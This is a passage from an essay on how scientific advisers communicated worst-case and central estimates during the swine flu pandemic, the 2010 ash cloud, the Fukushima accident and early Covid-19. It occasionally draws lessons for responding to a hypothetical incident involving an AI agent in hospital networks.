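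Even at 1 in 1,000, some precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing an old school for a day costs €5,000 and would prevent €10 million of harm if the earthquake came. Closing it is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 2,000. Emptying the whole city might cost €10 million a day and prevent €1 billion of harm, which is worthwhile only above 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, then, officials should close the school but not evacuate the city. Many people dislike putting a price on lives, but officials who refuse to do so still have to decide when to close the school.

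Jordan and colleagues recommended that governments set such thresholds in advance, weighing costs and benefits. A lower threshold means more false alarms but fewer missed earthquakes. When the probability is always small, at least one of these error rates will be high whatever threshold officials choose. The commission also admitted that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term precautions such as building codes.

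An adviser should say both how much the risk has changed and how large it is. "A hundred times more likely than usual" may cause panic if people hear nothing else, while "1 in 1,000" alone sounds like reassurance that it is safe to sleep at home. On the evening of 31 March, the commission might have said something like, "A destructive earthquake this week is unlikely, but it is much more likely than it was last summer, and we cannot rule it out. Many old buildings here would not survive one. If you live in one and feel a strong shock, go outside once the shaking stops, and sleep somewhere else if you can."

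An adviser on an AI incident has no long record of past events from which to calculate such odds. But the second half of that statement, the half that would have helped Vittorini, doesn't require precise odds.

### How Britain got to 65,000 deaths

On 23 April 2009, laboratories confirmed cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, in Mexico and the United States. Britain had its first cases four days later. SAGE met on 5 May, the first time it was used in an emergency, and met 22 times before finishing in January. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, later reviewed the response for the British governments.

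British emergency planners work with a "reasonable worst case", the most severe course of events they judge plausible enough to prepare for, rather than the one they expect. Planning guidance published by APSE describes it as a challenging version of an event that excludes highly implausible ones. British advisers used the idea again after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and during Covid-19 in 2020.

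For a pandemic, the modellers on a SAGE subgroup built it by multiplying three numbers:

deaths = population × attack rate × case fatality rate

Before 2009, planners feared a severe virus descended from bird flu. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) uses an attack rate (the share of the population that falls ill) of 50 per cent and a case fatality rate (the share of those people who die) of up to 2.5 per cent. In a population of 60 million, that means 30 million people ill and up to 750,000 dead. A risk assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), warned that combining the two figures could be misleading, since both were unlikely to be so high at once. It advised local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths.

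On 29 June 2009, SAGE urgently asked its modellers for figures that fitted the new virus, and the government released them on 16 July. Fergus Walsh, the BBC's medical correspondent, set out part of the calculation that night. With a fatality rate of 0.1 per cent, as Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, explained, an attack rate of 5 per cent would mean 3,100 deaths, 10 per cent would mean 6,200, and 30 per cent would mean 19,000. The headline figure of 65,000 corresponds to an attack rate of 30 per cent and a fatality rate of 0.35 per cent:

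62 million × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000

About 30 people in Britain had died of swine flu at the time, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. The government lowered its worst case to 19,000 deaths on 3 September and to 1,000 on 22 October. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) records 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010. Science in Parliament (2011) gives a count of 474 and reports that even more people died when the virus returned the following winter.

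The July figure was so high mainly because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Suppose doctors know of 10,000 cases and 30 deaths, so the fatality rate appears to be 0.3 per cent. If another 90,000 people caught the virus and barely noticed, the true rate is 0.03 per cent, and the worst case falls to a tenth of what it was. Hine found that many infected people in 2009 had no symptoms and that many others were already immune to similar viruses, which made the attack rate hard to estimate as well. Ministers kept asking for forecasts even though their crisis committee had heard at its first meeting on the pandemic, on 27 April, that there was too little data for good modelling.

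### A figure for planners becomes a forecast

Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, was very careful to tell reporters that the 65,000 figure was for planning and not a prediction. Hine found that some journalists reported it responsibly, but that the public still got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Walsh had expected this, writing of his fellow journalists that "given a range, the tendency is to go for the extremes."

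The people Hine interviewed generally agreed that the term was unhelpful, since "reasonable" makes a very unlikely outcome sound fairly likely. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reached much the same view, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), and wanted the public to hear about "most probable scenarios" as well. Planners seem to have accepted the point, as a later pandemic plan released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) acknowledges that people misunderstood the word in 2009. The plan also warns that such figures do not account for drugs, hygiene and hospital care, all of which should reduce deaths.

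Some of Hine's interviewees also objected to the method. If modellers choose the most pessimistic value for every input, the combination can become extremely unlikely. For example, if the attack rate and the fatality rate each have a 1 in 10 chance of being as high as assumed, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100. A third such input makes it 1 in 1,000. The inputs may not be independent, so the real chance could be higher, but readers can't tell from the word "reasonable" how likely the scenario is.

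Some also suspected that planners had chosen the inputs to fit the budget. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons committee, told MPs that the earlier plans used a fatality rate of about 2 per cent, based on the 1918 pandemic (Parallel Parliament, *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, 2011). Bird flu had killed a far higher share of the people known to have caught it, but the committee heard that the health service could not plan for that. In the same debate, MPs heard that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had called the reasonable worst case a subjective term, and had recalled two chief scientific advisers asking why planners did not use bird flu's rate of 60 per cent. The term seems unavoidably subjective, since someone has to decide where "plausible" ends, and the honest course is to say who decided and why.

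The government's defence was that planners need an upper bound, because if they prepare for the reasonable worst case, they will probably be able to cope with whatever happens. This is a good argument, since undertakers need to know how many bodies there might be, and an average forecast would not help them in a bad year. Hine's review contains some evidence for it. In May 2009 the Home Office asked how many extra deaths local services in England and Wales could handle, and found problems with burial space, crematoria and the supply of doctors and coroners. By August every region had a plan for its share of 65,000 deaths.

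An upper bound does not require anyone to pay for full protection up to that level. According to an official paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), organisations should weigh the costs and benefits of preparing at different levels, and continue planning beyond the reasonable worst case.

Miller thought no minister, including Andy Burnham, the health secretary of the time, could have withheld the 65,000 figure. He wanted ministers to emphasise the most likely outcome instead. That might not have helped much in July. Even the 3,100 deaths that Walsh worked out for a low attack rate were nearly seven times the eventual toll, so a "most probable scenario" would quite possibly have been badly wrong as well. By the autumn the government had a good central estimate but kept talking about the worst case. Hine found that the modellers' forecasts for the second wave were very accurate, and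 that the government never used them in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions.

Hine recommended that SAGE publish its forecasts regularly, partly because a figure that changes every week is less newsworthy. The pandemic cost Britain £1.2 billion, including £1 billion for drugs, according to Digital Health's *Hine calls for evaluation of flu line* (2010). She still judged the response "proportionate and effective", since officials had to buy the drugs before they knew how mild the virus was.

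### How much ash is too much?

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted under a glacier and sent ash towards Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, so pilots had long followed a simple rule, which Miller summarised as "If it is visible, do not fly through it." The rule works well enough where a pilot can see a plume and fly around it, but it is much less useful when thin ash spreads over a whole continent. Regulators had no agreed safe concentration, so they treated any ash in the forecast as too much and closed the airspace.

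Earth scientists had known for years that this could happen. But in 2009 officials removed the risk of natural disasters disrupting aviation from the national risk assessment, and Miller could not find anyone who admitted responsibility. According to SASIG (2010), a local-government aviation group, MPs asked Lord Adonis, transport secretary during the eruption, why Britain had been so unprepared, and he told them to ask the Civil Aviation Authority. The disruption cost the British economy hundreds of millions of pounds.

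Over the next few days, regulators and engineers asked the engine makers how much ash their engines could take, based on tests and past encounters with ash. They could have done this at any time in the previous ten years. On 20 April the Civil Aviation Authority reopened British airspace under a new limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. In May it allowed flights of limited duration at up to 4 milligrams, provided the engine maker agreed. Zero tolerance had left officials no decision to make, but with a numerical limit they could use a map of forecast concentrations to close only the worst areas.

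The limit worked as a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that switches the response from one option to another. Jordan's proposed thresholds for earthquakes would do the same. A trigger depends on reliable measurements, and forecasts of ash concentration were uncertain. Officials also had to rely on companies with a commercial interest in the answer. The engine makers wanted their customers flying again, but they would also have shared the blame if an engine had failed, so their assurances were more credible than the airlines' demands to resume flights.

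An AI incident could easily produce a rule like the one for ash. "Disconnect any hospital where there is any sign of the agent" would disconnect all nine hospitals if investigators found a single failed login at each, even though the rule sounds safe. Somebody needs to ask the developer and the security staff beforehand what level of activity is dangerous, and how they know.

### What each number is for

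In a live incident, an adviser should give officials a worst case and a central case, and explain what each is for. The central case is what the adviser thinks is most likely to happen. In July 2009 a minister could have said: "We are asking hospitals and mortuaries to plan for up to 65,000 deaths, so that they can cope if we are unlucky. We expect far fewer. We can't give you a reliable figure until blood tests show how many people have already had the virus." The minister would have been admitting that there was no good central estimate yet, and telling people what would produce one.

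At L'Aquila, the central case was that no major earthquake would follow, which justified keeping the shops open. The worst case was an earthquake like the one in 1703, and people in old houses should have used that case to decide where to sleep after a strong tremor. De Bernardinis told the public only about the central case and presented it as certain.

Ministers also have to choose whether to act on the worst case or the most likely one. Hine observed that governments short of information tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. They can instead act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to make that choice consciously, which they can do only if their advisers have distinguished between the two cases.

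For the hospitals, the worst case might be that the agent has reached all nine of the other hospital groups and can return after staff remove it. Managers could use this to decide how many paper appointment lists to print before five o'clock, which costs little if the agent never arrives. The central case might be that it has reached one or two of the groups, and investigators could use this to decide where to look next. If the specialists can't agree on a central case, the adviser should give the health secretary both versions and say which findings would show that one is wrong.

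## 2011: the Fukushima nuclear accident seen from Tokyo, London and Washington

Eleven months after the ash cloud, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power station, and advisers in three capitals had to work out how much worse things could get. Japan's prime minister had to decide whom to evacuate, ministers in London wanted to know whether British people should leave Tokyo, and officials in Washington had to tell Americans how far to stay from the plant. The advisers had very little data, and much of it came from the company that ran the plant. Based on their worst cases, they arrived at safety distances of between 20 and 250 kilometres from the plant.

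### Reactors without power

The Fukushima Daiichi plant is about 225 kilometres from central Tokyo and belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three of the plant's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and they shut down as designed. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so pumps have to keep water moving over it. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a wave about 13 metres high flooded the basements that held the electrical panels and emergency generators, and the pumps stopped.

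The water then boiled away until the fuel's metal casing was hot enough to react with steam and produce hydrogen, as von Hippel and Schoeppner explain in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*. The gas leaked out of the containment, the thick concrete shell around each reactor, and collected in the ordinary building above. Reactor 1's building exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, according to the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016), and reactor 3's exploded two days later. The fuel in reactor 2 also melted, but without an explosion.

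On 15 March the building of reactor 4 exploded. This was alarming because workers had moved all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool near the top of the building for maintenance. The containments and buildings of the other three reactors eventually held back about 98 per cent of their radioactive caesium, which makes land uninhabitable for decades. The pool was outside any containment, and the explosion had destroyed the walls and roof around it. If the water ran out and the fuel caught fire, the caesium would go straight into the open air.

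### The company that held the evidence

For years, TEPCO had known more about the danger than anybody else. In the spring of 2008 a contractor calculated for the company that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reports that the company's engineers then began to study breakwaters and seawalls, but that in July a senior manager, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old, lower estimate in the meantime. The head of the engineers' group saw this as "buying time". In 2012 TEPCO's own inquiry still concluded that its employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami, and the details came out only at criminal trials from 2017.

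Outsiders therefore had to rely on a company that did not always pass on what its engineers knew. Prime Minister Naoto Kan also had official advisers, but they had limits too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima in review* (2012) called the government and the company "astonishingly unprepared, at almost all levels".

Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, flew to the plant with Kan on the morning of 12 March. When Kan asked about hydrogen, Madarame told him there would be no explosion, because nitrogen filled the containment and left no oxygen for the hydrogen to burn in. That afternoon reactor 1's building exploded. Madarame had been right about the containment, but hydrogen had leaked into the building around it, which was full of air. Kan had asked about the plant, but Madarame's answer covered only the containment. He could have briefly added that hydrogen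 could explode if it leaked, and that he didn't know whether it had.

In 2012, Madarame admitted his profession's failings to parliament. Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* quotes him as saying that while safety standards improved elsewhere, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

### A forecast nobody used and a word nobody could say

Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive fallout would land. A government manual from 2000 made its results "basic information" for deciding on evacuations, as the Science Council of Japan points out, but officials did not manage to use them during the accident. SPEEDI combines weather forecasts with an estimate of how much radioactive material is escaping, and nobody had that estimate. Even without it, SPEEDI could have shown which way the wind would carry a release of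 any size. Three later reports, one of them the Japanese government's own, concluded that officials should have used the system.

The government at first withheld SPEEDI's results from the public as well. Meanwhile, people from the town of Namie moved away from the plant to suburbs about 30 kilometres out, where the radiation was higher. Iwasaki (2013) notes that they had no information about the levels. The official zones were circles, but rain had brought down most of the fallout in a strip to the north-west. An adviser who could not estimate how much fallout was coming could perhaps still have warned people leaving that afternoon not to go north-west.

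TEPCO's choice of words caused a longer argument. The company's manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of the fuel, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of 'meltdown'*. Muto, by then a vice-president, spoke of a "possibility of meltdown" until 14 March. Then the president, Masataka Shimizu, sent him instructions to stop using the word, and for two months the company said "core damage" instead. It used the word "meltdown" in May, after a new simulation showed that nearly all the fuel in one reactor had melted.

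Three lawyers who investigated for TEPCO thought it highly likely that Shimizu had come under government pressure (The Japan Times, 2016). Somebody in Kan's government had been unhappy that the company released a photograph of reactor 1's wrecked building without asking. The lawyers found no direct evidence of an order to avoid the word "meltdown", and Yukio Edano, the government's spokesman during the accident, denied that he or Kan had given one, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company not to use the word 'meltdown'*. But the prime minister's office did insist on approving press information in advance, and *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (Quintana, 2012) reports that an official inquiry blamed this for delays.

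TEPCO (2016) apologised. Dale Klein, a former American nuclear regulator who led a panel overseeing the company's reforms, defended TEPCO in The Japan Times (2016), saying that staff had been concentrating on making the reactor safe and not on vocabulary. That is fair to the engineers, but it doesn't excuse the president, who was concerned enough about vocabulary to ban a word. "Core damage" covers anything from a few cracked fuel rods to molten fuel on the floor, so an official who heard it in March could not tell which to plan for. TEPCO could have given the public a figure and its uncertainty: "We think more than 5 per cent of the fuel has melted, and it may be nearly all of it."

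### The paper that did not exist

Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, for a worst-case scenario, and received it on 25 March. The Japan Times (2012) obtained a copy under the information disclosure law. In Kondo's scenario, another hydrogen explosion damages reactor 1 and releases so much radiation that every worker has to leave. With nobody there to repair the cooling, reactors 1, 2 and 3 are lost, and the fuel in pool 4 melts through the concrete.

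Kondo then worked out how far people would have to move, using limits from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Where caesium on the ground exceeded 1,480 kilobecquerels per square metre, the government would force people to leave. Above 555 kilobecquerels, it would help those who wanted to go. If pool 4 released as much caesium as one or two reactor cores contain (it held the equivalent of 2.4), forced relocation might extend 170 kilometres from the plant and voluntary relocation 250 kilometres, far enough to include central Tokyo. The figures were very rough. Kondo assumed a steady wind in one direction and ignored hills, so he could give distances but not the size of the contaminated area.

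Kondo didn't think his scenario would happen. In The Japan Times (2012) he called it "total fiction", and said he had written it to find out what might have to be done to stop the crisis from escalating. It was good advice for that purpose, because it traced the disaster back to the workers leaving and recommended technical ways to prevent each step. According to the Daily Herald, Kondo also thought the authorities would have had a week or two to widen the evacuation zone. Telling the people of Tokyo this would probably have reassured them more than any other true statement.

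Kan's government showed the paper to only a few senior officials and then treated it as Kondo's personal document until the end of the year, according to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012). One official said that "we decided to treat it as if it never existed". The minister Goshi Hosono said later that the government had wanted to avoid "excessive and unnecessary worry". According to Quintana, foreign companies with staff in Tokyo asked at an official briefing on 31 March what the government's worst case was. A foreign ministry official repeatedly declined to answer and maintained that the capital was open for business.

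The Japanese government had some reason to keep its worst case secret for fear of panic. Greater Tokyo has 35 million people, and if even a tenth of them had taken to the roads, some would have died there. Recent experience in Britain had also shown how easily the public mistakes a planner's upper limit for a forecast. But foreign governments were publishing worst cases, so secrecy did not keep people calm. The government could have published Kondo's distances with his estimate of a week or two of warning, and said that if the workers had to abandon the plant, it would start moving people, beginning with those closest to the plant.

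It is hard to say more about how ministers weighed this, because the nuclear task force Kan chaired kept no records of its meetings. In January 2012 Edano asked officials to reconstruct the minutes from whatever notes people had taken.

### London's question

Britain did keep minutes, and Martyn Thomas, the former Y2K consultant, reproduced two sets of them in *JB's advice about Fukushima* (Thomas, 2013), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list. SAGE first met at half past two on 13 March, with five people in Whitehall and six on the telephone. Its job was to give COBR a reasonable worst case and a most likely case on which to base advice to British people around Tokyo.

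SAGE members admitted that they had information only from international organisations and websites, with nothing directly from the Japanese authorities, and that they did not know how well the cooling was working. John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser, agreed to ask Japan for more information. In the most likely case, the cooling held and emissions stayed modest. In the reasonable worst case, the cooling failed, and molten fuel broke out of one reactor and reacted explosively with the concrete below, throwing radioactive material 500 metres into the air. SAGE then added the worst weather for Tokyo, with wind blowing towards the city and rain washing the material down onto it.

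Even then, SAGE expected only a "very limited" amount to reach Tokyo. It noted that Chernobyl had a 30-kilometre zone around it, and that nothing suggested a larger one would have protected people much better from direct radiation. People in Tokyo could stay indoors while the plume passed. SAGE concluded unanimously that they did not need to leave.

The minutes contained one bad mistake. SAGE had heard that the three reactors already shut for maintenance "provide no threat". Reactor 4 was one of them, and its building exploded two days later. The statement was accurate enough about the reactor, but it left out the fuel pool higher in the building. Madarame had made the same kind of error about the hydrogen.

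Beddington told BCCJ Acumen, a magazine for British businesses in Japan, that the Cabinet Office had wanted something more dramatic (*The "Nuclear Sideshow"*, 2011). SAGE therefore considered an "enhanced" worst case with releases from three reactor cores and the equivalent of six more in the pools, though it did not know exactly what the pools contained. Its advice about Tokyo stayed the same. Beddington's talk *Fukushima* (May 2011) gave modelled doses for a worst case of this kind in millisieverts, a measure of the harm that radiation may do to the body. A child who spent 48 hours outdoors in Tokyo would receive about 3 millisieverts, a little more than most people get from natural sources in a year.

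### Explaining it on the telephone

Beddington also took questions from British residents on conference calls through the embassy in Tokyo. According to a listener's notes in *Japan Nuclear Update* (Atkinson, 2011), Beddington and his colleagues used the 15 March call to describe the worst case, said it would need an exclusion zone of 50 kilometres at most, and told the head of the British School that radiation was no reason to stay closed. The calls were practical and quick, since parents could ask a government scientist by evening about what they had read in that morning's newspapers.

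Two days later the government changed its advice, telling British people to keep 80 kilometres from the plant and to "consider leaving" Tokyo. According to notes of a British Embassy briefing on 18 March, Beddington said the wider zone was a precaution in case the pool at reactor 4 dried out, while the new advice on Tokyo was about disrupted transport and supplies, not radiation. He told residents that "consider leaving" would become "leave" only if the worst case began to happen, and that they would know in a week or so whether there was reason to worry. If a plume did come, he said, there would be plenty of warning, and pregnant women, nursing mothers and children could take iodine tablets to protect their thyroids.

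Some of his other answers were too confident. Asked about contamination in Tokyo, he replied, "Implications to people in Tokyo – none." He dismissed more cautious French advice as "not based on science". He also said that any problem with tap water would come from broken sewage pipes, not radiation. On 23 March the city's authorities found radioactive iodine in the tap water above the Japanese limit for infants, and told parents not to give the water to babies. The limit was cautious and the warning was soon lifted, so babies were probably in little danger. But parents who remembered the call had reason to wonder whether his other answers were wrong too.

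In *JB's advice about Fukushima*, the engineer Matthew Squair (2013) argued more broadly that Beddington had not made clear how uncertain the first assessment was, and that people therefore lost trust when the worst case changed a few days later. He thought Beddington should have begun by explaining how hard it was to work out from a distance what was going on, a difficulty SAGE had recorded in its own minutes. Thomas replied by asking whether anyone on the mailing list could have done better. But Squair's suggestion would have been easy to follow. Beddington could have started the call by saying "We are working from websites, and we expect to revise this", and the change on 17 March would then have looked like an expected revision.

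### Fifty miles

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended on 16 March that Americans leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant, four times the distance the Japanese government had chosen. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, explained the figure in a letter to a senator and included the computer output (NRC, 2011).

The NRC ran the first of two calculations in the small hours of 15 March. Staff assumed that reactor 2's containment had failed completely and that radioactive material poured out unfiltered for about ten hours, in light winds with a little rain. Under American guidelines, officials should act to protect people who might receive more than 10 millisieverts. The model gave these doses:

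| Distance from the plant | Dose in the model | Multiple of the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 950 millisieverts | 95 |
| 20 miles | 630 millisieverts | 63 |
| 30 miles | 370 millisieverts | 37 |
| 50 miles | 81 millisieverts | 8 |

The table of calculated doses stopped at 50 miles, so it showed that people there could be in danger, but not that people at 60 miles would be safe. An official who saw only the recommendation could easily have thought that the danger ended at 50 miles. Of the 81 millisieverts calculated for that distance, 67 came from four days near contaminated ground, which is why leaving would help so much.

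A day later the NRC ran a second calculation, assuming damage to 30 per cent of the fuel in reactors 2 and 3 and all of the fuel in pool 4. By then Jaczko wrongly believed that the pool had lost its water, and he told Congress so that afternoon. *Oak Ridge researchers prove Fukushima Unit 4 spent fuel pool NEVER a danger*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, blames sketchy information and faulty logic for the mistake. Another post on the blog, *Jaczko defends incorrect 50-mile evacuation order at Fukushima*, complains that the advice insulted an ally's experts and burdened roads that the disaster had already strained.

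The mistake about the pool mattered less to the 50-mile distance than these critics suggest. The first calculation left the pool out and still gave a dose eight times the guideline. The second assumed a release about a quarter larger, but gave lower doses because the wind was stronger and some of the radioactivity had already decayed. Both calculations assumed that a containment would fail completely, and this was their weak point.

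Jaczko's staff had agreed with him. In transcripts quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Wider U.S. Evacuation at Fukushima Supported in NRC Transcripts* (2012), his senior official Bill Borchardt tells him, "If this happened in the U.S., we would go out to 50 miles." In his letter, Jaczko defends the advice as "borne out as appropriate", because three cores had turned out to be badly damaged and Japan had raised its estimate of the release. This claims too much, since the release he had modelled never happened. He needed only to call the advice a reasonable precaution for people who could leave fairly easily. American emergency planners did not adopt 50 miles as their standard. When campaigners petitioned for larger planning zones around American plants, an NRC commissioner wrote that expanding the existing 10-mile zones was not the answer (NRC, 2013).

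### The overflow tank

On 16 March TEPCO sent up a helicopter, and a brief glimpse of the pool convinced the company that it still held enough water to cover the fuel. Staff at the NRC's operations centre continued to doubt this for more than a week. TEPCO might have persuaded them sooner if it had been open about everything else.

The company was right that day, but it later became wrongly confident. From 22 March it sprayed water into the pool from the long arm of a concrete pump. Staff saw water running into the overflow tank and concluded that the pool was full, but some of the spray was going straight into the tank. The company only discovered this on 12 April, when it hung a measuring instrument and a camera from the arm.

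Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated how much this might have mattered. The fuel was hot enough to evaporate about 80 tonnes of water a day, which would have exposed its top half by about 25 March. By 10 April TEPCO had added roughly 1,000 tonnes, enough to replace 12.5 days of evaporation, and the new water would have taken about two days to heat up. These additions would have delayed the exposure until about 8 April, and a fire would have started the next day. A leaky gate prevented the fire by accident. Workers had flooded the space above the empty reactor before the earthquake, and as the level in the pool fell, about 600 tonnes of that water leaked through the gate into the pool.

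Even with the winds of 9 April, which blew mostly out to sea, a fire would have forced 1.6 million people to move. With the winds of 19 March, the figure is 35 million. The two physicists stress that this is close to the worst case, because a fire could have started that early only if the earthquake had also cracked the pool. Atomic Insights and the physicists agree that the fuel stayed under water but disagree about whether that is reassuring. The physicists have the better case, since TEPCO was not measuring the pool's water level. Kondo's pool fire scenario seems to have been more realistic than he believed.

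### Deaths from radiation and deaths from leaving

The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) reports that nobody died from direct exposure to radiation. It credits the workers under the plant's director, Masao Yoshida, the people supporting them "and perhaps luck". (Yoshida had been one of the managers who resisted building for a 15.7-metre wave.) But Japan's labour ministry has accepted that radiation caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The United Nations committee on radiation, quoted in an encyclopaedia article on doc.surf, found no harm to residents' health that it could trace directly to radiation from the accident. It estimates that average doses in evacuated communities were below 10 millisieverts in the first year.

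The evacuation did much more measurable harm than the radiation. At its peak, 160,000 people had left their homes. By March 2020, officials had linked 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, including those of sick and elderly people who lost their usual care. The count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so not all of these deaths were due to the nuclear evacuation, but it is far larger than any count of deaths from radiation.

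Some experts conclude that the compulsory evacuation was a mistake. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (2014) argues that even severe nuclear accidents are likely to cause few or no early deaths from radiation, so planners can save more lives by reducing the dangers of "over-evacuation". On this view, most people could have sheltered at home for a few days and then decided for themselves whether to leave.

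The main reply is that nobody knew the doses would be low. Kan had to choose before anyone could tell that the containments would hold back 98 per cent of the caesium, or that a gate would leak. The doses were also low partly because people had left, and many would have left even without an order. When Beddington spoke in London that May, other speakers warned that people evacuating themselves could cause many more deaths than an organised evacuation (Foundation for Science and Technology, *The Japanese earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident*, 2011).

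Both arguments are about the evacuation as a whole, but officials made several separate decisions. Ordering healthy families out on the first nights did them fairly little harm and protected them from something that might have been terrible. Moving bedridden patients before anyone had found them a bed and a doctor at their destination made much less sense, and some patients would have been safer staying indoors for two days with the windows closed. The government also widened the zone repeatedly, so many people had to move more than once. Keeping people away for years is harder to justify on grounds of uncertainty, because by then officials could measure the radiation. An adviser who offers a minister only "evacuate" or "don't evacuate" hides these choices.

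### Did London do best?

The British government came out of the accident with the best reputation of the three. Tokyo stayed safe without an evacuation. Huhne (2011), the energy secretary, pointed to the role of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) in coordinating advice on the safety of Britons in Japan. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, faced questions in public, and the government published SAGE's minutes.

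The British government also had the easiest question to answer. Kan was responsible for everyone in Japan, and any evacuation he ordered would uproot people, some of whom would die. The British government had no duty to evacuate anyone. It could advise its citizens to stay, then advise them to leave if staying began to look wrong, while the Japanese authorities managed the roads and shelters. Beddington could be calm because the people he was advising were already 225 kilometres from the plant. Jaczko was in a similar position. He could be cautious because his advice would move only a small number of people and do them little harm.

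The question also covered only a short period. SAGE worked out what would happen to people's health while a plume passed over Tokyo, whereas Kondo looked at where people could live afterwards. SAGE's minutes mention long-term clean-up only in and around the plant. Both could have been right. If pool 4 had burned with the wind towards Tokyo, staying inside with the windows shut might have kept people safe for a weekend, but the government might still have had to empty the city for decades. A leaky gate may have prevented that fire, so London was partly lucky that its advice was enough.

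During the crisis, an official in the British business department, which housed Beddington's office, wrote, "We really need to show the safety of nuclear," according to emails published by The Ferret. Nothing in the minutes suggests that this influenced SAGE, whose members had good technical reasons for their view. But the government wanted new nuclear power stations, and its advisers' calm assessment would have been more convincing if officials in the same department had not been hoping for it.

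Even so, London was the only one of the three capitals to give the public both a worst case and a way to respond to it. It advised people to stay indoors for up to 48 hours if the plume came, and to give children iodine. People could act on Washington's advice, but the NRC gave them little idea of what would allow them to return. Kondo's paper listed things for engineers to protect, but the public didn't know about it. The most useful briefing would have combined Kondo's distances and his week or two of warning with Beddington's instructions for the first two days.

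British planners afterwards wanted COBR to have a single source of scientific advice in a nuclear emergency, according to the UK government. This would spare ministers from settling disagreements between departments, but they should still hear other estimates. At 80 kilometres, the highest dose was just under 10 millisieverts in Beddington's model and 81 in the NRC's. The models assumed different releases, weather and periods of exposure, so neither result disproves the other. A minister who saw both would have learned that the answer depended mostly on how completely a containment might fail, and could have asked about that.

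### Checking the operator's word

On the call of 18 March, somebody asked Beddington how anyone could know whether the Japanese government was telling the whole story. He answered that it could not hide a series of explosions. That was true, but the pool could have boiled down with no explosion until it was too late. A better answer was to measure the radiation directly. Britain was sending a small military team to do this at its embassy, as the UK government's *Responding to Japanese nuclear crisis* describes, so that its advice to residents would not depend on anybody's word.

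AI developers often hold the evidence about an incident, much as TEPCO did. In the hospital case, the hospitals' own network records could serve the same purpose as the radiation meter at Fukushima. If the developer's engineers have looked at the machine and seen that the agent's program is no longer running, they have a direct measurement, but if they think it has stopped because the alerts have stopped, their evidence is indirect, like that from the overflow tank.

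## 2020–2025: Covid-19 and the British inquiry into scientific advice

SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, about a week before doctors confirmed Britain's first cases. It was not designed for a long emergency, but it met 105 times over the next two years and drew on more than 350 scientists. A public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge, later examined its minutes, ministers' papers and some participants' private notes. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, but that governments repeatedly acted too late. The advice was partly to blame for the delay in March 2020, whereas in September 2020 ministers rejected clear advice.

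### A week in March

On 12 March 2020 Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told a press conference that Britain was about four weeks behind Italy, where the virus had already overwhelmed hospitals. Later counts of deaths suggest the gap was closer to two weeks. SAGE's minutes of 16 March put the doubling time, the number of days infections take to double, at five to six days. A week later, on the day Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown, the minutes put the doubling time for patients in intensive care at three to four days.

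The gap between those estimates looks small, but it greatly changes the cost of waiting. If infections double at a steady rate, a delay multiplies them by:

2^(days of delay ÷ doubling time)

Here is the sum for the slowest and fastest of SAGE's figures:

| Doubling time | Growth in a week | 10,000 infections become | Time to grow sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 22,000 | 24 days |
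| 3 days | 5 times | 50,000 | 12 days |

A minister who believed the slower figure could think that another week of preparation would roughly double the problem, but at the faster rate the problem would become five times as large. As the last column shows, if Covid patients fill a sixteenth of the intensive care beds, the beds run out in 24 days at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

SAGE misjudged how far the epidemic had advanced mainly because Britain could test so few people. The data also arrived late. On 13 March SAGE noted that the modellers' figures were five to seven days old. If infections double every three days, a six-day-old count is only a quarter of the current number. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by that date that the true number of cases was several times higher than the earlier estimate.

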